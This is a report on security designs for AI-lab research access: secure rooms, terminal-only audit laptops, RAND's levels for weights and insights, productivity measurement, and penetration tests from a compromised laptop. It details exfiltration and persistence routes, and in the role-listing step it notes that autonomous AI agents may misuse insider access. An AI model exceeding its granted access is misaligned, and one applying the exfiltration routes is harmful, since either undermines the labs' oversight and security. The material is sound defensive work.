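The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires workstations to be in secure rooms. Every machine on the air-gapped network, and every place from which people use the network, must be inside a Red Zone, including the parts of the network outside the Weight Enclaves. A Black Zone can be in the same building, but it has no network path to protected information.

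The rules for Red Zones draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's standard for rooms that hold highly classified material:

- Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that muffles sound. There are no windows unless safety rules require them.
- Shielding blocks radio signals that equipment gives off, which could reveal the information it processes. All equipment uses cables, and wireless devices are forbidden.
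- People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect anyone following close behind.
- Two authorised people have to be present at all times. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort.

An attacker who can't get in through an everyday laptop has to use a corrupt employee, a tampered component or malicious data that passes the import checks. A Red Zone also guards against filming the screen with a phone, which someone using a PAW at home can do. Phones are forbidden in the room, and a second person may notice one.

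Thiergart and colleagues allow researchers to work from remote offices, for example in San Francisco, instead of travelling to the data centre. Each office must meet the same rules and connect through two encryption devices from different suppliers. But nobody can check on a training run from home. Keeping one room open around the clock under the two-person rule would take 336 person-hours a week, or more than eight people working 40 hours each.

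The clearance rule may be the harder one to meet. A researcher without the top clearance needs a cleared colleague nearby all day, and staff have to log everything the researcher does. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. Vetting matters because an employee with the right clearance can pass most of the physical controls.

### Audit laptops that are only terminals

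In an Alignment Forum post, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose a lighter version for outside safety auditors. Auditors do better work with direct access to a model's weights, but sharing the weights risks a leak. The post's main example is a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of a company Mistral had shared it with.

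One of their suggestions is a secure reading room where auditors hand over their phones before entering. The other is a hardened laptop with no USB ports, printer output or external display connection. Its minimal operating system only checks the user's identity and opens a tunnel to the AI company's research system. The company can lock the laptop remotely if it detects unusual activity.

This laptop is stricter than an ordinary PAW because it runs no research tools locally. It is also a sound way to use a virtual desktop, since it doesn't handle email or web pages. In a case like Mistral's, the partner would never have received a file to leak.

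Volkov and colleagues expect the laptop to make theft much slower and more error-prone. It does this for USB copying, but a dishonest auditor could still copy data by filming the screen if they could run an encoding program on the company's system. At the 1.5 Mbit/s that one developer reached between two phones, copying 140 GB of weights would take more than eight days of continuous filming. The company would therefore need to cap the display stream, and a reading room offers better protection for code and algorithmic insights.

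The post is an opinion piece and tests neither idea. It says that secure rooms in universities and cities with many AI companies could easily be cost-effective, but leaves the calculation for later. It also leaves open whether working in such a room would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten.

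## Measuring what each design costs researchers

Guesses about lost productivity vary widely, as the range for the auditors' reading room shows. An organisation can narrow its own range by timing the same research tasks before and after it changes the design. It needs several weeks of timings from before the change, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | What can mislead |
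|---|---|---|
| Time to a working session | Time from opening the laptop to the first command that runs on the development host, including logins and queues | The queue for GPUs may have grown for other reasons |
| Typing delay | Film the keyboard and screen in slow motion, or have a script press a key and time the change on screen | A test from the office misses the delay at home |
| Dropped sessions | Count disconnections per person per week, and the minutes until the person is working again | Idle timeouts look like faults in the log |
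| Time to get a package in or a plot out | Time from the first request to a file that works, including refusals | People stop asking for things they expect to wait for |
| Support requests | Count those about access, per 100 researchers | The number also falls when people give up |
| Workarounds found | Search for unapproved tunnels and private copies, with the same effort each time | A harder search finds more |

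Moving teams to the new design in random order makes the comparison fairer than relying on volunteers, because people who expect trouble don't volunteer. The teams still waiting to move show what would have happened without the change, including any effect of the whole cluster being busier that month.

### Delay on the screen

Researchers notice network delay most when each letter they type has to travel to the server and back before it appears, as it normally does in an SSH terminal or on a virtual desktop. A remote editor or notebook page displays the text directly on the laptop, so typing feels normal even over a slow connection, and the researcher waits only to open a file or run something.

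Tolia, Andersen and Satyanarayanan (2006), in *Quantifying interactive user experience on thin clients*, developed a way to measure how responsive thin clients, machines that mainly display a remote desktop, are to their users. Thin clients worked well on networks with low delay and high bandwidth. On worse networks, delay was a bigger problem than lack of bandwidth, and tasks that need constant feedback suffered most. *On the performance of wide-area thin-client computing* (2006) also reported that delay was often the main limit over long distances, and that techniques for saving bandwidth often made overall performance worse. An administrator who compresses the picture more to stay within a limit on outgoing data may therefore make the desktop slower to respond.

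Distance sets a minimum delay that more bandwidth can't reduce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so every 100 km between the researcher and the server adds at least 1 ms to the round trip. That makes the minimum 20 ms for a desktop 2,000 km away and 100 ms for one 10,000 km away, plus the time the server takes to draw the screen.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarises the usual guidance on what delays people tolerate. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, one within a second preserves the flow of thought, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. Dragging and scrolling need a response within 200 ms. According to *Measuring and simulating latency in interactive remote rendering systems* (2019), people stop connecting an action with its result once the delay passes 160 ms. By these figures, a remote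 desktop on the researcher's continent should be comfortable to use over a good network, but one on another continent may not be.

Both papers cite a controlled study in which people explored data through interactive charts. When every action took an extra 500 ms, they examined less of the data and learned less from it. This study is probably the closest match to a researcher looking through training plots. Timing can't measure this loss because it consists of things people fail to notice.

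There is less evidence on programmers. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a randomised test on VS Code users that removed a 200 ms delay before the editor showed stored AI suggestions. Users accepted no more suggestions than before. But the average time to display a suggestion fell by only 8.9%, and the margin of error on accepted suggestions was about ±12 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The test is also weak evidence about typing delay, which affects every letter. *Are we collaborative yet?* (2026) cites a more relevant experiment on shared text editing, in which users made more errors as the delay grew.

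A virtual desktop can also be faster than the setup it replaces. *Accelerating Remote Display Performance* reports tests from 2008 with Matlab, a program for numerical work, over a connection with a 10 ms round trip. Opening an edit window took 2.9 seconds when SSH forwarded the program's windows to the user's machine, but 1.3 seconds on a VNC desktop. The software is old, but an organisation should still make the same kind of comparison, testing a virtual desktop against the connection its researchers use now, which may already be slow.

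Expectations also affect complaints. *Impact of delayed response on Wearable Cognitive Assistance* (2020) notes that people react strongly to a response slower than they expected but don't notice a fast one. Complaints may therefore peak just after researchers give up a fast local setup, so a second measurement a few months later is worthwhile.

### Waiting for packages and results

Trusted research environments provide some of the best evidence on daily work inside a restricted system, although most of their users analyse existing data rather than train large models. ESRC (2024), Britain's research council for the social sciences, ran a voluntary ten-minute survey of users from 8 July to 30 September. In *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024*, Welpton (2025) reports that most found it easy to navigate the environment and locate their data. Once they had access, they found the procedures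 for importing files and exporting results the most unclear and bureaucratic part, and they were increasingly frustrated by the lack of computing power. Welpton doesn't give the number of respondents, and a voluntary survey may attract people with complaints.

Users of SecureLab, one of these environments, gave similar answers. Gyimes's *SecureLab User Experience Survey* lists faster processing and faster access to data among the main areas for improvement. In response, SecureLab set up an internal repository of packages for the statistics language R, which it updates weekly, and introduced a quicker import form. Respondents to both surveys seem to have minded the remote screen less than the waiting.

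A single missing package can lead to a long series of requests. Iveson and Deary (2019), in *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland*, describe 442 days of using a monitored room in Edinburgh. They filled in seven forms to get specialist R packages, two more when those turned out to need other packages, and another because some didn't work with the installed version of the editor. Outside the room, the package installer would normally have fetched the dependencies automatically. An organisation should therefore time the whole task, until the code runs, and not just the approval of each form.

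The time allowed for checking Iveson and Deary's results also increased, from 5 to 10 working days for intermediate results and from 15 to 20 for final results. Social scientists can plan around such a delay, but a loss curve that arrives two weeks late doesn't help a researcher decide whether to stop a training run.

Managers may not hear about these delays if they ask only the people who run the system. For *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 of the 73 operators they approached and judged the security processes for classical statistics to be mature. Operators can describe a process accurately without knowing how long the wait for a package feels to the person waiting.

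Researchers also lose the tools and settings they have built up on their own machines, which UK TRE's *TRE Satellite Event notes* record as a barrier. UK Data Service's *Future Data Services* lists "home-from-home computing environments" among ESRC's recommendations. AI researchers could bring their editor settings into the research zone with fairly little effort, but someone should review any settings file that can run commands, because an attacker can use it to run their own commands at startup.

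DARE UK's *Understanding the TRE landscape* reports that 70% of British trusted research environments (TREs) offer GPUs or other AI computing, up from under half in 2023. That figure doesn't measure how long users wait for a GPU.

Figures from another organisation are hard to reuse. *Understanding the barriers researchers face in accessing sensitive data* (van Hemert, Symmons and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of two environments accredited under the same law, one allowed things the other refused. *The challenges of replication* (Williams, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team repeated its own study of diabetes and COVID-19 in a second environment. The team had the same staff and the original code, but differences in the data and the systems still made the work difficult. A before-and-after comparison in one organisation avoids many of these differences.

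### Where a new way of connecting saved time

Open OnDemand, a free web portal for using a supercomputer from a browser, has produced some of the best results for remote work. Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Idaho National Laboratory study demonstrates the impact of incorporating Open OnDemand* (2023) reports that the laboratory cut the average time between opening an account and submitting a first job by a factor of 19. The study ran from March 2020 to September 2021. Neither organisation is neutral, because the Ohio centre makes the portal and the laboratory staff who measured the benefit had chosen to install it.

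The maker's own figures are less dramatic. A flier from the Ohio Supercomputer Center (2023) gives medians for 1,712 accounts created in 2017. Portal users first logged in after 11.9 days and SSH users after 15.1 days. Most of that wait can't have much to do with the software, since people who take 12 days to log in are probably busy with other things. The time from first login to first job is more informative, and it was about 20 hours shorter for portal users. However, people who chose the portal may have differed from those who chose SSH. Both sets of figures also describe newcomers, and a researcher who already works on the cluster every day would gain less.

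When the Idaho laboratory took the portal down for maintenance at short notice, its data centre's power use fell by roughly 3.7%. SSH still worked, but many people preferred to wait. An organisation that moves everyone to one convenient gateway should therefore count downtime among the gateway's drawbacks.

Google built BeyondCorp, which checks the user and the device instead of trusting the office network, and its own accounts of the system are also favourable. Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017) write in *Migrating to BeyondCorp* that Google made the change without reducing productivity. According to *BeyondCorp 5* (2017), explaining the system during new employees' training virtually eliminated their support requests about remote access.

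*BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and Saltonstall, 2023) reports that the last 20% of Google's migration to zero trust took disproportionate effort, because some uses didn't fit a system built mainly around web traffic. AI researchers who attach debuggers to programs on GPU nodes may well be in that 20%. If so, a company could record a smooth change for most of its staff while its researchers struggled.

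### Google's trial without internet access

In July 2023, Google planned a trial in which some employees would work on desktop computers without general internet access. CNBC's *Google restricting internet access to some employees to reduce cyberattack risk* describes the plan from internal material. Google first selected more than 2,500 people, but after feedback it let them opt out and invited volunteers. The computers could still open internal web tools and Google sites such as Drive and Gmail, and employees who needed the internet for their jobs could get an exception. Some employees would also lose administrator rights, so they couldn't install software. Schneier (2023), in *Google Reportedly Disconnecting Employees from the Internet*, noted that Google had not confirmed the story.

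Letting employees opt out was a sensible way to avoid resentment, but it made the trial a weaker test of how much time the restriction took from them. Those who would have lost the most time were the most likely to opt out, so results from those who stayed would understate the loss. An organisation that runs a similar trial can keep the opt-out and record how many people use it and why. CNBC reported on the trial as it began and gives no results.

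The restriction was also milder than those on a privileged access workstation. Outside email still arrived through Gmail, and malware could have tried to send files out through Gmail or Drive. Even so, Google softened the plan, which suggests that a strict ban on browsing would meet more resistance from researchers who look things up all day.

### When whole projects have to wait

Stricter security can delay entire training runs, and login times don't capture that delay. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards for research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The statement concerns isolating workloads, such as programs that run model-written code. It doesn't cover desktops or how researchers log in, so it isn't evidence of the expense or delay a virtual desktop causes. OpenAI gave no total in money or working hours. It was also holding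 back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, partly to gather more evidence about the model's behaviour, so security engineering doesn't account for all of the delay.

The University of Florida had to start again after building a secure research system that researchers couldn't afford to use. NIST's *An Action Plan for High Performance Computing Security* (2016), a working draft, includes the university's account. The university built the system between March and 1 July 2014 to meet a contract. Its consultants knew how to protect a stable public service but not a university's constantly changing research. The system was "orders of magnitude too expensive" for even the best-funded medical project, and it was too inflexible. The university took more time to plan the second system. Testing a prototype with a handful of real projects for a few weeks might have exposed the problem earlier.

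### Ten minutes a day

A small daily delay adds up across a large group:

hours lost per year = researchers × minutes lost per day ÷ 60 × working days

If 300 researchers each lose 10 minutes a day over 230 working days, they lose 11,500 hours. At 1,700 hours a year for each full-time post, that is about 6.8 posts, or 2.3% of the group's working time. If the restriction affects only 60 of them, the loss is 2,300 hours, or about 1.4 posts.

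Delays can also waste hardware. If each of those 60 people has an eight-GPU node reserved during the ten minutes, 18,400 GPU-hours go unused each year.

The main weakness of this calculation is that it treats every lost minute as equal. A researcher who waits ten minutes once, at the start of the day, can read a paper in the meantime. Another who waits 30 seconds on 20 occasions loses the same ten minutes, but each wait is long enough for attention to drift. Assuming it takes two minutes after each wait to remember the next step, the second researcher would lose 50 minutes a day, and 300 such researchers would lose 57,500 hours a year, or about 34 posts. An organisation should therefore count the waits longer than ten seconds as well as measure their total length.

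An average across people can mislead in the same way. If 270 researchers lose nothing and 30 lose 100 minutes a day, the average is still ten minutes. The 30 may be the ones who debug the largest training runs, and they may find the design unworkable even though the average loss looks minor. Reporting the median and the worst-affected tenth separately would reveal the problem.

### When researchers build their own way in

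People who find a secure system too slow may stop using it. *Are we collaborative yet?* describes an experiment on JAP, a network people use to hide their identities online. Over many months, the experimenter occasionally added delay, and the number of users fell in proportion to the seconds added.

AI researchers have to use the cluster, so when the approved connection is slow or unreliable, they may work around it. Without meaning any harm, someone whose virtual desktop keeps disconnecting might open an outbound tunnel from the development host to a vendor's relay, and someone who waits days for file exports might keep a private copy of the code on an everyday laptop. Users at the San Diego Supercomputer Center similarly kept choosing insecure notebooks over a safer method with more steps. The Turing Institute chose remote desktops largely to prevent such workarounds.

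A researcher's workaround often lacks the controls that made the official route slow. A private tunnel may bypass the gateway's device check, logs and egress limit. An uncapped tunnel from a node that can read the weights defeats the limits on official sessions, just as an uncapped Git push does. A private copy of the code stays on the laptop after the organisation withdraws the researcher's access. A strict design can therefore be less secure than a looser one that everybody uses, even if only a few people evade it.

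The NIST draft's rule of thumb is that ease of use trades off directly against security. SATRE's *Trusted Research Environment users* (2023) argues instead that these environments must be usable to be safe. The rule of thumb holds for many individual restrictions, such as a ban on web browsing. But San Diego's notebook proxy made the safer method the easier one, and an internal package mirror can remove both paperwork and uncontrolled downloads. An organisation should look for such changes before it asks researchers to accept more delay.

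To find workarounds, administrators need both technical monitoring and honest answers from researchers. They can watch for large downloads to laptops and for the signs of editor tunnels in MITRE's catalogue, and they can ask researchers anonymously what they do when the official route fails. Researchers will stop admitting to tunnels if the first person who does is punished, so it works better to close the tunnel at once, find out which delay led the researcher to open it, and fix that too. Where the firewall blocks outbound traffic by default, a rise in refused requests for relay addresses just after a design change may mean that the new design is too slow for someone's work.

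## Matching designs to roles and testing the result

Strict designs take time from researchers and tempt some of them to set up their own access, so an organisation shouldn't impose one on people who never handle model weights. It can give each role the least restrictive design that protects what that role can access, then test that design by attacking it from an ordinary laptop.

### From a role to a connection

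The choice takes five steps:

1. List the roles by the work people do, whatever their job titles. A researcher who also answers alerts at night has two roles. AI agents need an entry too, since Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, count autonomous agents among the insiders who could misuse their access.
2. Write down what each role has to touch. "Access to the weights" is too vague, because prompting a model, running new code on its weights and copying a checkpoint are separate needs.
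3. Decide which attacker to resist, separately for weights and for code.
4. Choose the placement, meaning the machine with the least access on which people in the role can still do their work.
5. Choose the connection with the least friction that passes the four questions about a compromised laptop.

To pass, a design must prevent an attacker from logging in from another machine. Copying anything valuable in bulk must take much longer than the organisation needs to notice it. After a wipe, staff must be able to find and remove whatever the attacker planted. Misuse of a live session is harder to judge because most designs allow it. A design passes that test if the organisation could tolerate an intruder doing everything the session permits until someone notices.

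If no type of connection passes the test, the sensitive files are in the wrong place. For example, if a researcher's shell can read and copy checkpoints, switching from a remote editor to a notebook won't prevent this, but moving the checkpoints behind a tool that returns only results might.

### The designs side by side

The table assumes that malware stays on the everyday laptop and acts as the user. It also assumes an access gateway that admits only managed devices. The gateway protects every design except the vendor's relay and the vendor-run workspace, which bypass it.

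| Design | Log in from elsewhere? | Use a live session? | Copy in bulk? | Keep access after a wipe? | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH or remote editor, key in hardware | No | Yes | Yes, up to the egress limit | Through a planted key, job or startup file | Low |
| Tunnel through a vendor's relay | Yes, with a stolen account session | Yes | Yes, unless the limit covers the relay | Through any of those, or a tunnel that restarts by itself | Very low |
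| Hosted notebook behind the gateway | No | Yes | Yes, up to the egress limit | Through a planted token or extension, or a running kernel | Low |
| Vendor-run workspace open to the internet | Yes, with a stolen cookie | Yes | Yes, often through a code host | Through a planted token or an added SSH key | Very low |
| Virtual desktop, other channels closed | No | Yes, by reading the screen and typing | Only through the screen | A planted program can run but can't easily report back | Moderate |
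| Dedicated workstation (PAW) required | No | No | Only files already exported to the laptop | Not to the research zone | High |

The friction ratings are rough judgements because no published study seems to compare all these designs on the same researchers. A remote editor and a notebook behind the gateway score almost the same, so researchers can use whichever they prefer, except on hosts that run untrusted code, where a browser protects the laptop better.

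Only the PAW prevents misuse of a live session from the everyday laptop, and it has the highest friction. For every other design, safety depends on what the session can reach. Putting the PAW in an access-controlled room does not change the last row, but it protects the workstation from theft and its screen from cameras.

### RAND's levels for weights and insights

The research organisation RAND has published two matching sets of five security levels. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) covers weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and each higher level adds measures against a stronger class of attacker. The table lists measures that affect how researchers connect.

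| Level | Attacker it should stop | Weights | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; access requires a hardware key | Managed, encrypted devices; approved browser extensions only |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Nobody can read the weights directly, outside an isolated network | No personal devices, even over a VPN or remote desktop; limits on clipboard and screen capture |
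| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware caps all output; interfaces can't run arbitrary code; devices as limited as a Chromebook | Remote access only from approved offices; no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, or special hardware that never releases the weights | No remote work |

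Level 4 is a much bigger step for insights than for weights, because the rules for insights affect almost everyone who reads the code, while those for weights affect the people who use the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' rule, titled "Remote work from only approved fixed locations", limits these locations to a small set of static offices. A researcher's home, a hotel or a shared desk would not qualify, even if the VPN worked there.

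At level 3, RAND offers three ways to work with weights:

- Researchers use tools that the security team has certified as hard to abuse for extraction. A tool might accept text and return only the model's answer.
- Researchers run any code they like in an environment that caps its total output, for example at 1% of the size of the weights per year.
- Researchers work freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out electronic storage.

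RAND would allow up to 100 people to use the capped environment, up to 50 to use the isolated network, and up to 20 to copy the weights. RAND acknowledges that much existing work, including work that uses popular debugging and interpretability software, fits none of the three options because the software needs full access.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their framework is descriptive rather than prescriptive. It estimates what an organisation would probably need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and leaves the organisation to decide whether the protection is worth its price. An organisation can also choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

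The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed about several measures. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed for the 2024 report, some insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered output caps extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The 2026 study drew on a workshop with 20 participants, mostly security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research, so its levels are better evidence about attackers than about what researchers can work with.

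### Standards still in preparation

Formal standards may eventually settle some of this. NIST (2026) held a workshop in July, and its programme lists talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard", on a framework for AI data centre security from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and on the SL5 work. The SL3 standard doesn't seem to be public.

Guo and Tomlinson's analysis, a joint NIST and CAISI draft, was open for comment until 25 September 2026. It keeps the four zones of NIST's supercomputing standard and has users and administrators connect through the access zone. Guo and Tomlinson also suggest that high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves. They acknowledge that AI data centres lack established standards, and the draft sets no rules for laptops, virtual desktops or dedicated workstations.

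The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It surveys widely used security standards and finds them sound but not designed for AI training. Until better standards exist, it recommends starting from NIST's general catalogue of controls and documenting where a training cluster needs something different. It also recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

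### A laboratory that expects criminals

A hypothetical laboratory has 300 researchers and 25 administrators. It trains a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights take up 140 GB, and it wants to resist organised criminals, which corresponds to level 3. Everyone has a managed laptop without administrator rights, and the research zone blocks outbound traffic by default.

#### 240 researchers with remote editors

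Most researchers prepare data, write training code and debug it on small models. They use remote editors on personal development hosts, in a zone that holds no model weights, and log in with a hardware key and a 12-hour certificate. A second person must review the code of any job that reads the weights, because malware could otherwise submit such a job.

An attacker who hijacks one of these laptops can copy all the code its owner can read. The laboratory accepts this risk because stolen weights are more useful to criminals than a stolen training method. It limits the loss by giving each team access only to its own repositories. These researchers' code has roughly level 2 protection under RAND's scheme, because a remote editor sends the text of files to a laptop that also browses the web.

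Virtual desktops would keep that text off the laptop's disk. But if they slowed each of the 240 people down by ten minutes a day, the laboratory would lose 40 hours of work a day. It therefore moves only its most valuable training recipes to the stricter environment described next.

#### 60 researchers with virtual desktops

These researchers evaluate the full model, study its internals and debug faults that appear only at full size. Their virtual desktops can't read the weights, but they can reach two services that do:

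- Certified tools accept a prompt or the name of a test, and return an answer, a score or a chart.
- A debugging node runs the researcher's own code on a read-only checkpoint and returns text through a capped channel.

At RAND's example rate of 1% a year, the debugging node may return 1.4 GB annually, or about 3.8 MB a day. If 60 people share this equally, each gets 64 kB a day, or roughly 10,000 words. That is enough for error messages and summary figures but far too little for activations, which a program on the node has to analyse.

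The cap applies between the node and the desktop, so it doesn't slow the display. However fast the screen updates, it can only show data that has already reached the desktop. An attacker who filmed every frame would still need 25 years to extract the weights from the debugging node, even compressed to four bits each (about 35 GB).

The cap has to cover all accounts together. RAND also gives the example of a 1 GB monthly quota per researcher, for up to 50 accounts, but it had models of 1 TB or more in mind. Here, an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take out 50 GB a month and would have the compressed copy in three weeks. The laboratory has 60 researchers, which is within RAND's ceiling of 100 people but ten more than the 50 accounts in its example. The laboratory can open the debugging node to 50 people at a time, since the others can still use the certified tools.

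RAND recommends the stricter assumption that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory, because a thief can compress the weights and may need only some of them. A cap based on one percent of 14 GB would allow each researcher about 6 kB a day, or 1,000 words, which would make debugging very slow. The looser cap seems reasonable against criminals, because stealing even 14 GB would take ten years.

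Expiring permissions limit how long an attacker who hijacks a session can keep prompting the model. An ordinary shell that could change or freely copy checkpoints would justify a privileged access workstation (PAW), so the laboratory keeps a few PAWs at the office for the rare fault that requires such access.

#### 25 administrators with dedicated workstations

An attacker who hijacks an administrator's session can undo the protections for everyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive category. Because only 25 people are affected, the laboratory can accept the inconvenience of privileged access workstations (PAWs).

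Administrators still need other limits when they use the PAWs. Their administrative rights last only as long as a specific task, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend at level 3. RAND's ceiling of 20 people who can copy weights means at least five administrators shouldn't have that right. Each copy still needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Administrators on call take a privileged access workstation (PAW) home. If they had to travel to the office at night to restart a failed service, somebody would soon set up a way to connect from a personal laptop.

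### The same laboratory against a state

Suppose the laboratory now wants to resist the ordinary operations of a capable state, which corresponds to level 4.

The 60 researchers lose the most. RAND no longer trusts software to enforce the critical limits, so every connection out of the weights' environment passes through simple hardware that accepts requests for inference or training and can't run arbitrary code. The debugging node has to be removed. RAND's example cap rises to 5% a year, or about 19 MB a day for this model, but it now covers all outgoing data, including charts, logs and answers from the certified tools. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights have to wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has hijacked several employees' devices can't propose and approve one overnight.

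Whether the other 240 can keep their remote editors depends on how much the laboratory values its code. RAND's scheme would let it protect weights at level 4 and leave insights at level 2. Level 2 is weak protection against a state, which may have the computing power and engineers to use a stolen training method for years. Raising insights to level 4 would end work from home and rule out outside AI coding assistants. The laboratory would also have to disconnect production systems that run sensitive methods from the internet. If it can't accept those limits for everyone, it can restrict the most valuable methods to a small group in an approved office. The other researchers would keep remote editors but lose access to those methods.

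Administrators also have to work from approved offices, so a PAW at home is no longer enough. Keeping one administrator on site around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people before holidays and illness.

Experts disagree about how much physical protection a laboratory needs at this point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential against states. Because secure buildings and staff vetting can take years, the authors advise organisations that may need them to start early. A laboratory that still faces only criminals could consider these future needs when choosing its next office.

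If the laboratory becomes a top-priority target for the most capable states, it needs level 5, the level for which Thiergart and colleagues are writing their standard. At that level, remote work on insights ends altogether, and RAND expects research that needs direct access to the weights to move to a completely isolated network. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

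### Four tests from a compromised laptop

A design that looks sound on paper can fail because of one old server. At level 3, RAND recommends paying an outside team to try to break in, using employee credentials and the system's design and code. The four tests below are a cheaper start that an organisation's own staff can run.

The tester uses a standard laptop, with full control of its operating system, and an account with the same permissions as someone in the role. A file of random data stands in for the weights. Nobody warns the people who watch for alerts about the test. The tester should also complete a normal piece of work, because a system that blocks everyone would pass every other test.

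| Test | Pass condition | Usual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every key, cookie and token to another machine and try them all | Every system refuses them, and an alert reaches the security team | An old VPN that accepts a password and code; a forgotten exception for a travelling manager |
| Log in normally, then let a script act through the open session | The script reaches only what the role's list allows, and can't read the stand-in file or approve its own requests | Permissions left over from an earlier project; a home directory shared with nodes that hold weights |
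| Send out more data than the limit allows, by several routes at once | The total stays under the limit, and an alert arrives the same day | A limit that applies per session; a data transfer server that nobody counted |
| Report the laptop stolen and time the cut-off | New logins fail within 5 minutes, and open sessions close within 15 | Sessions that outlive their certificate; a second route for on-call staff |

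#### Reusing a copied credential

For the second machine, the tester should use one outside the organisation's network in one attempt and a colleague's managed laptop in another. Some gateways check only that a device is managed, not whose it is, so a credential stolen from one researcher would work on any other managed laptop the attacker controls. The tester should also try to request a new certificate with the stolen browser cookies.

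#### Acting through an open session

A live session is supposed to work, so the tester can't expect a refusal at the start. The pass condition comes from the list of what the role must touch, written in step 2 of the decision procedure. If that list is vague, nobody can say whether the script went too far. The script should try to submit a job that reads the stand-in file, since people often check direct access but overlook access through the scheduler. It should also leave behind an SSH key and a scheduled job, which staff should then try to find without being told where they are.

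#### Attempting a large transfer

The test file needn't be as big as a model. A 10 MB file is enough to test a limit of 3.8 MB a day, provided that the tester sends it through one account and also through two. The routes tested should include printed text, a Git push and any data transfer node that the cluster uses to exchange large datasets with outside storage.

At level 4, RAND adds a permanent version of this test. Software inside the protected environment keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside server, and any success shows the isolation has failed. A separate team starts from the machine that holds the weights and looks for ways out that the software wouldn't try.

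#### Timing the cut-off

The tester opens one session of each kind and starts a job that contacts a test server every few seconds. Then, preferably on a weekend night, the tester phones the help desk to report a stolen laptop, as a researcher would, and measures the time from the call until the last session has closed and the job can no longer do anything with the researcher's permissions.

None of the frameworks above sets a time for cutting off access, so the 5 and 15 minutes are only suggestions. At 10 Mbit/s, an attacker can copy 1.1 GB in 15 minutes, which is under 1% of the laboratory's weights but far more than a 10 MB code repository. A quick cut-off does little to stop code being copied, but it gives the attacker less time to set up another way in. It depends on people reporting losses promptly, and RAND recommends making reporting easy and free of blame.

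### Finding the routes nobody listed

The tester can try only known routes, and the most dangerous routes are often forgotten ones. Administrators can look for these by comparing session logs from development hosts and administrative servers with those from the access gateway. A session with no matching gateway session came in by another route, perhaps an old VPN or a modem that on-call staff use when the gateway is down.

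An emergency route may be necessary, but it has to pass the same four tests, and on-call staff should use it only from a PAW. Every other exception needs a named owner and an expiry date. On that date, someone should try to connect through it, because deleting an exception from the list doesn't always close the connection.

A design fails if any route is open, because an attacker needs only one. The fix depends on which test failed. If a copied credential works elsewhere, the organisation can usually bind it to a device or retire the system that accepted it. If a script in an open session reaches the weights, a better login won't help, and the organisation has to return to step 4 and move either the role or the weights.
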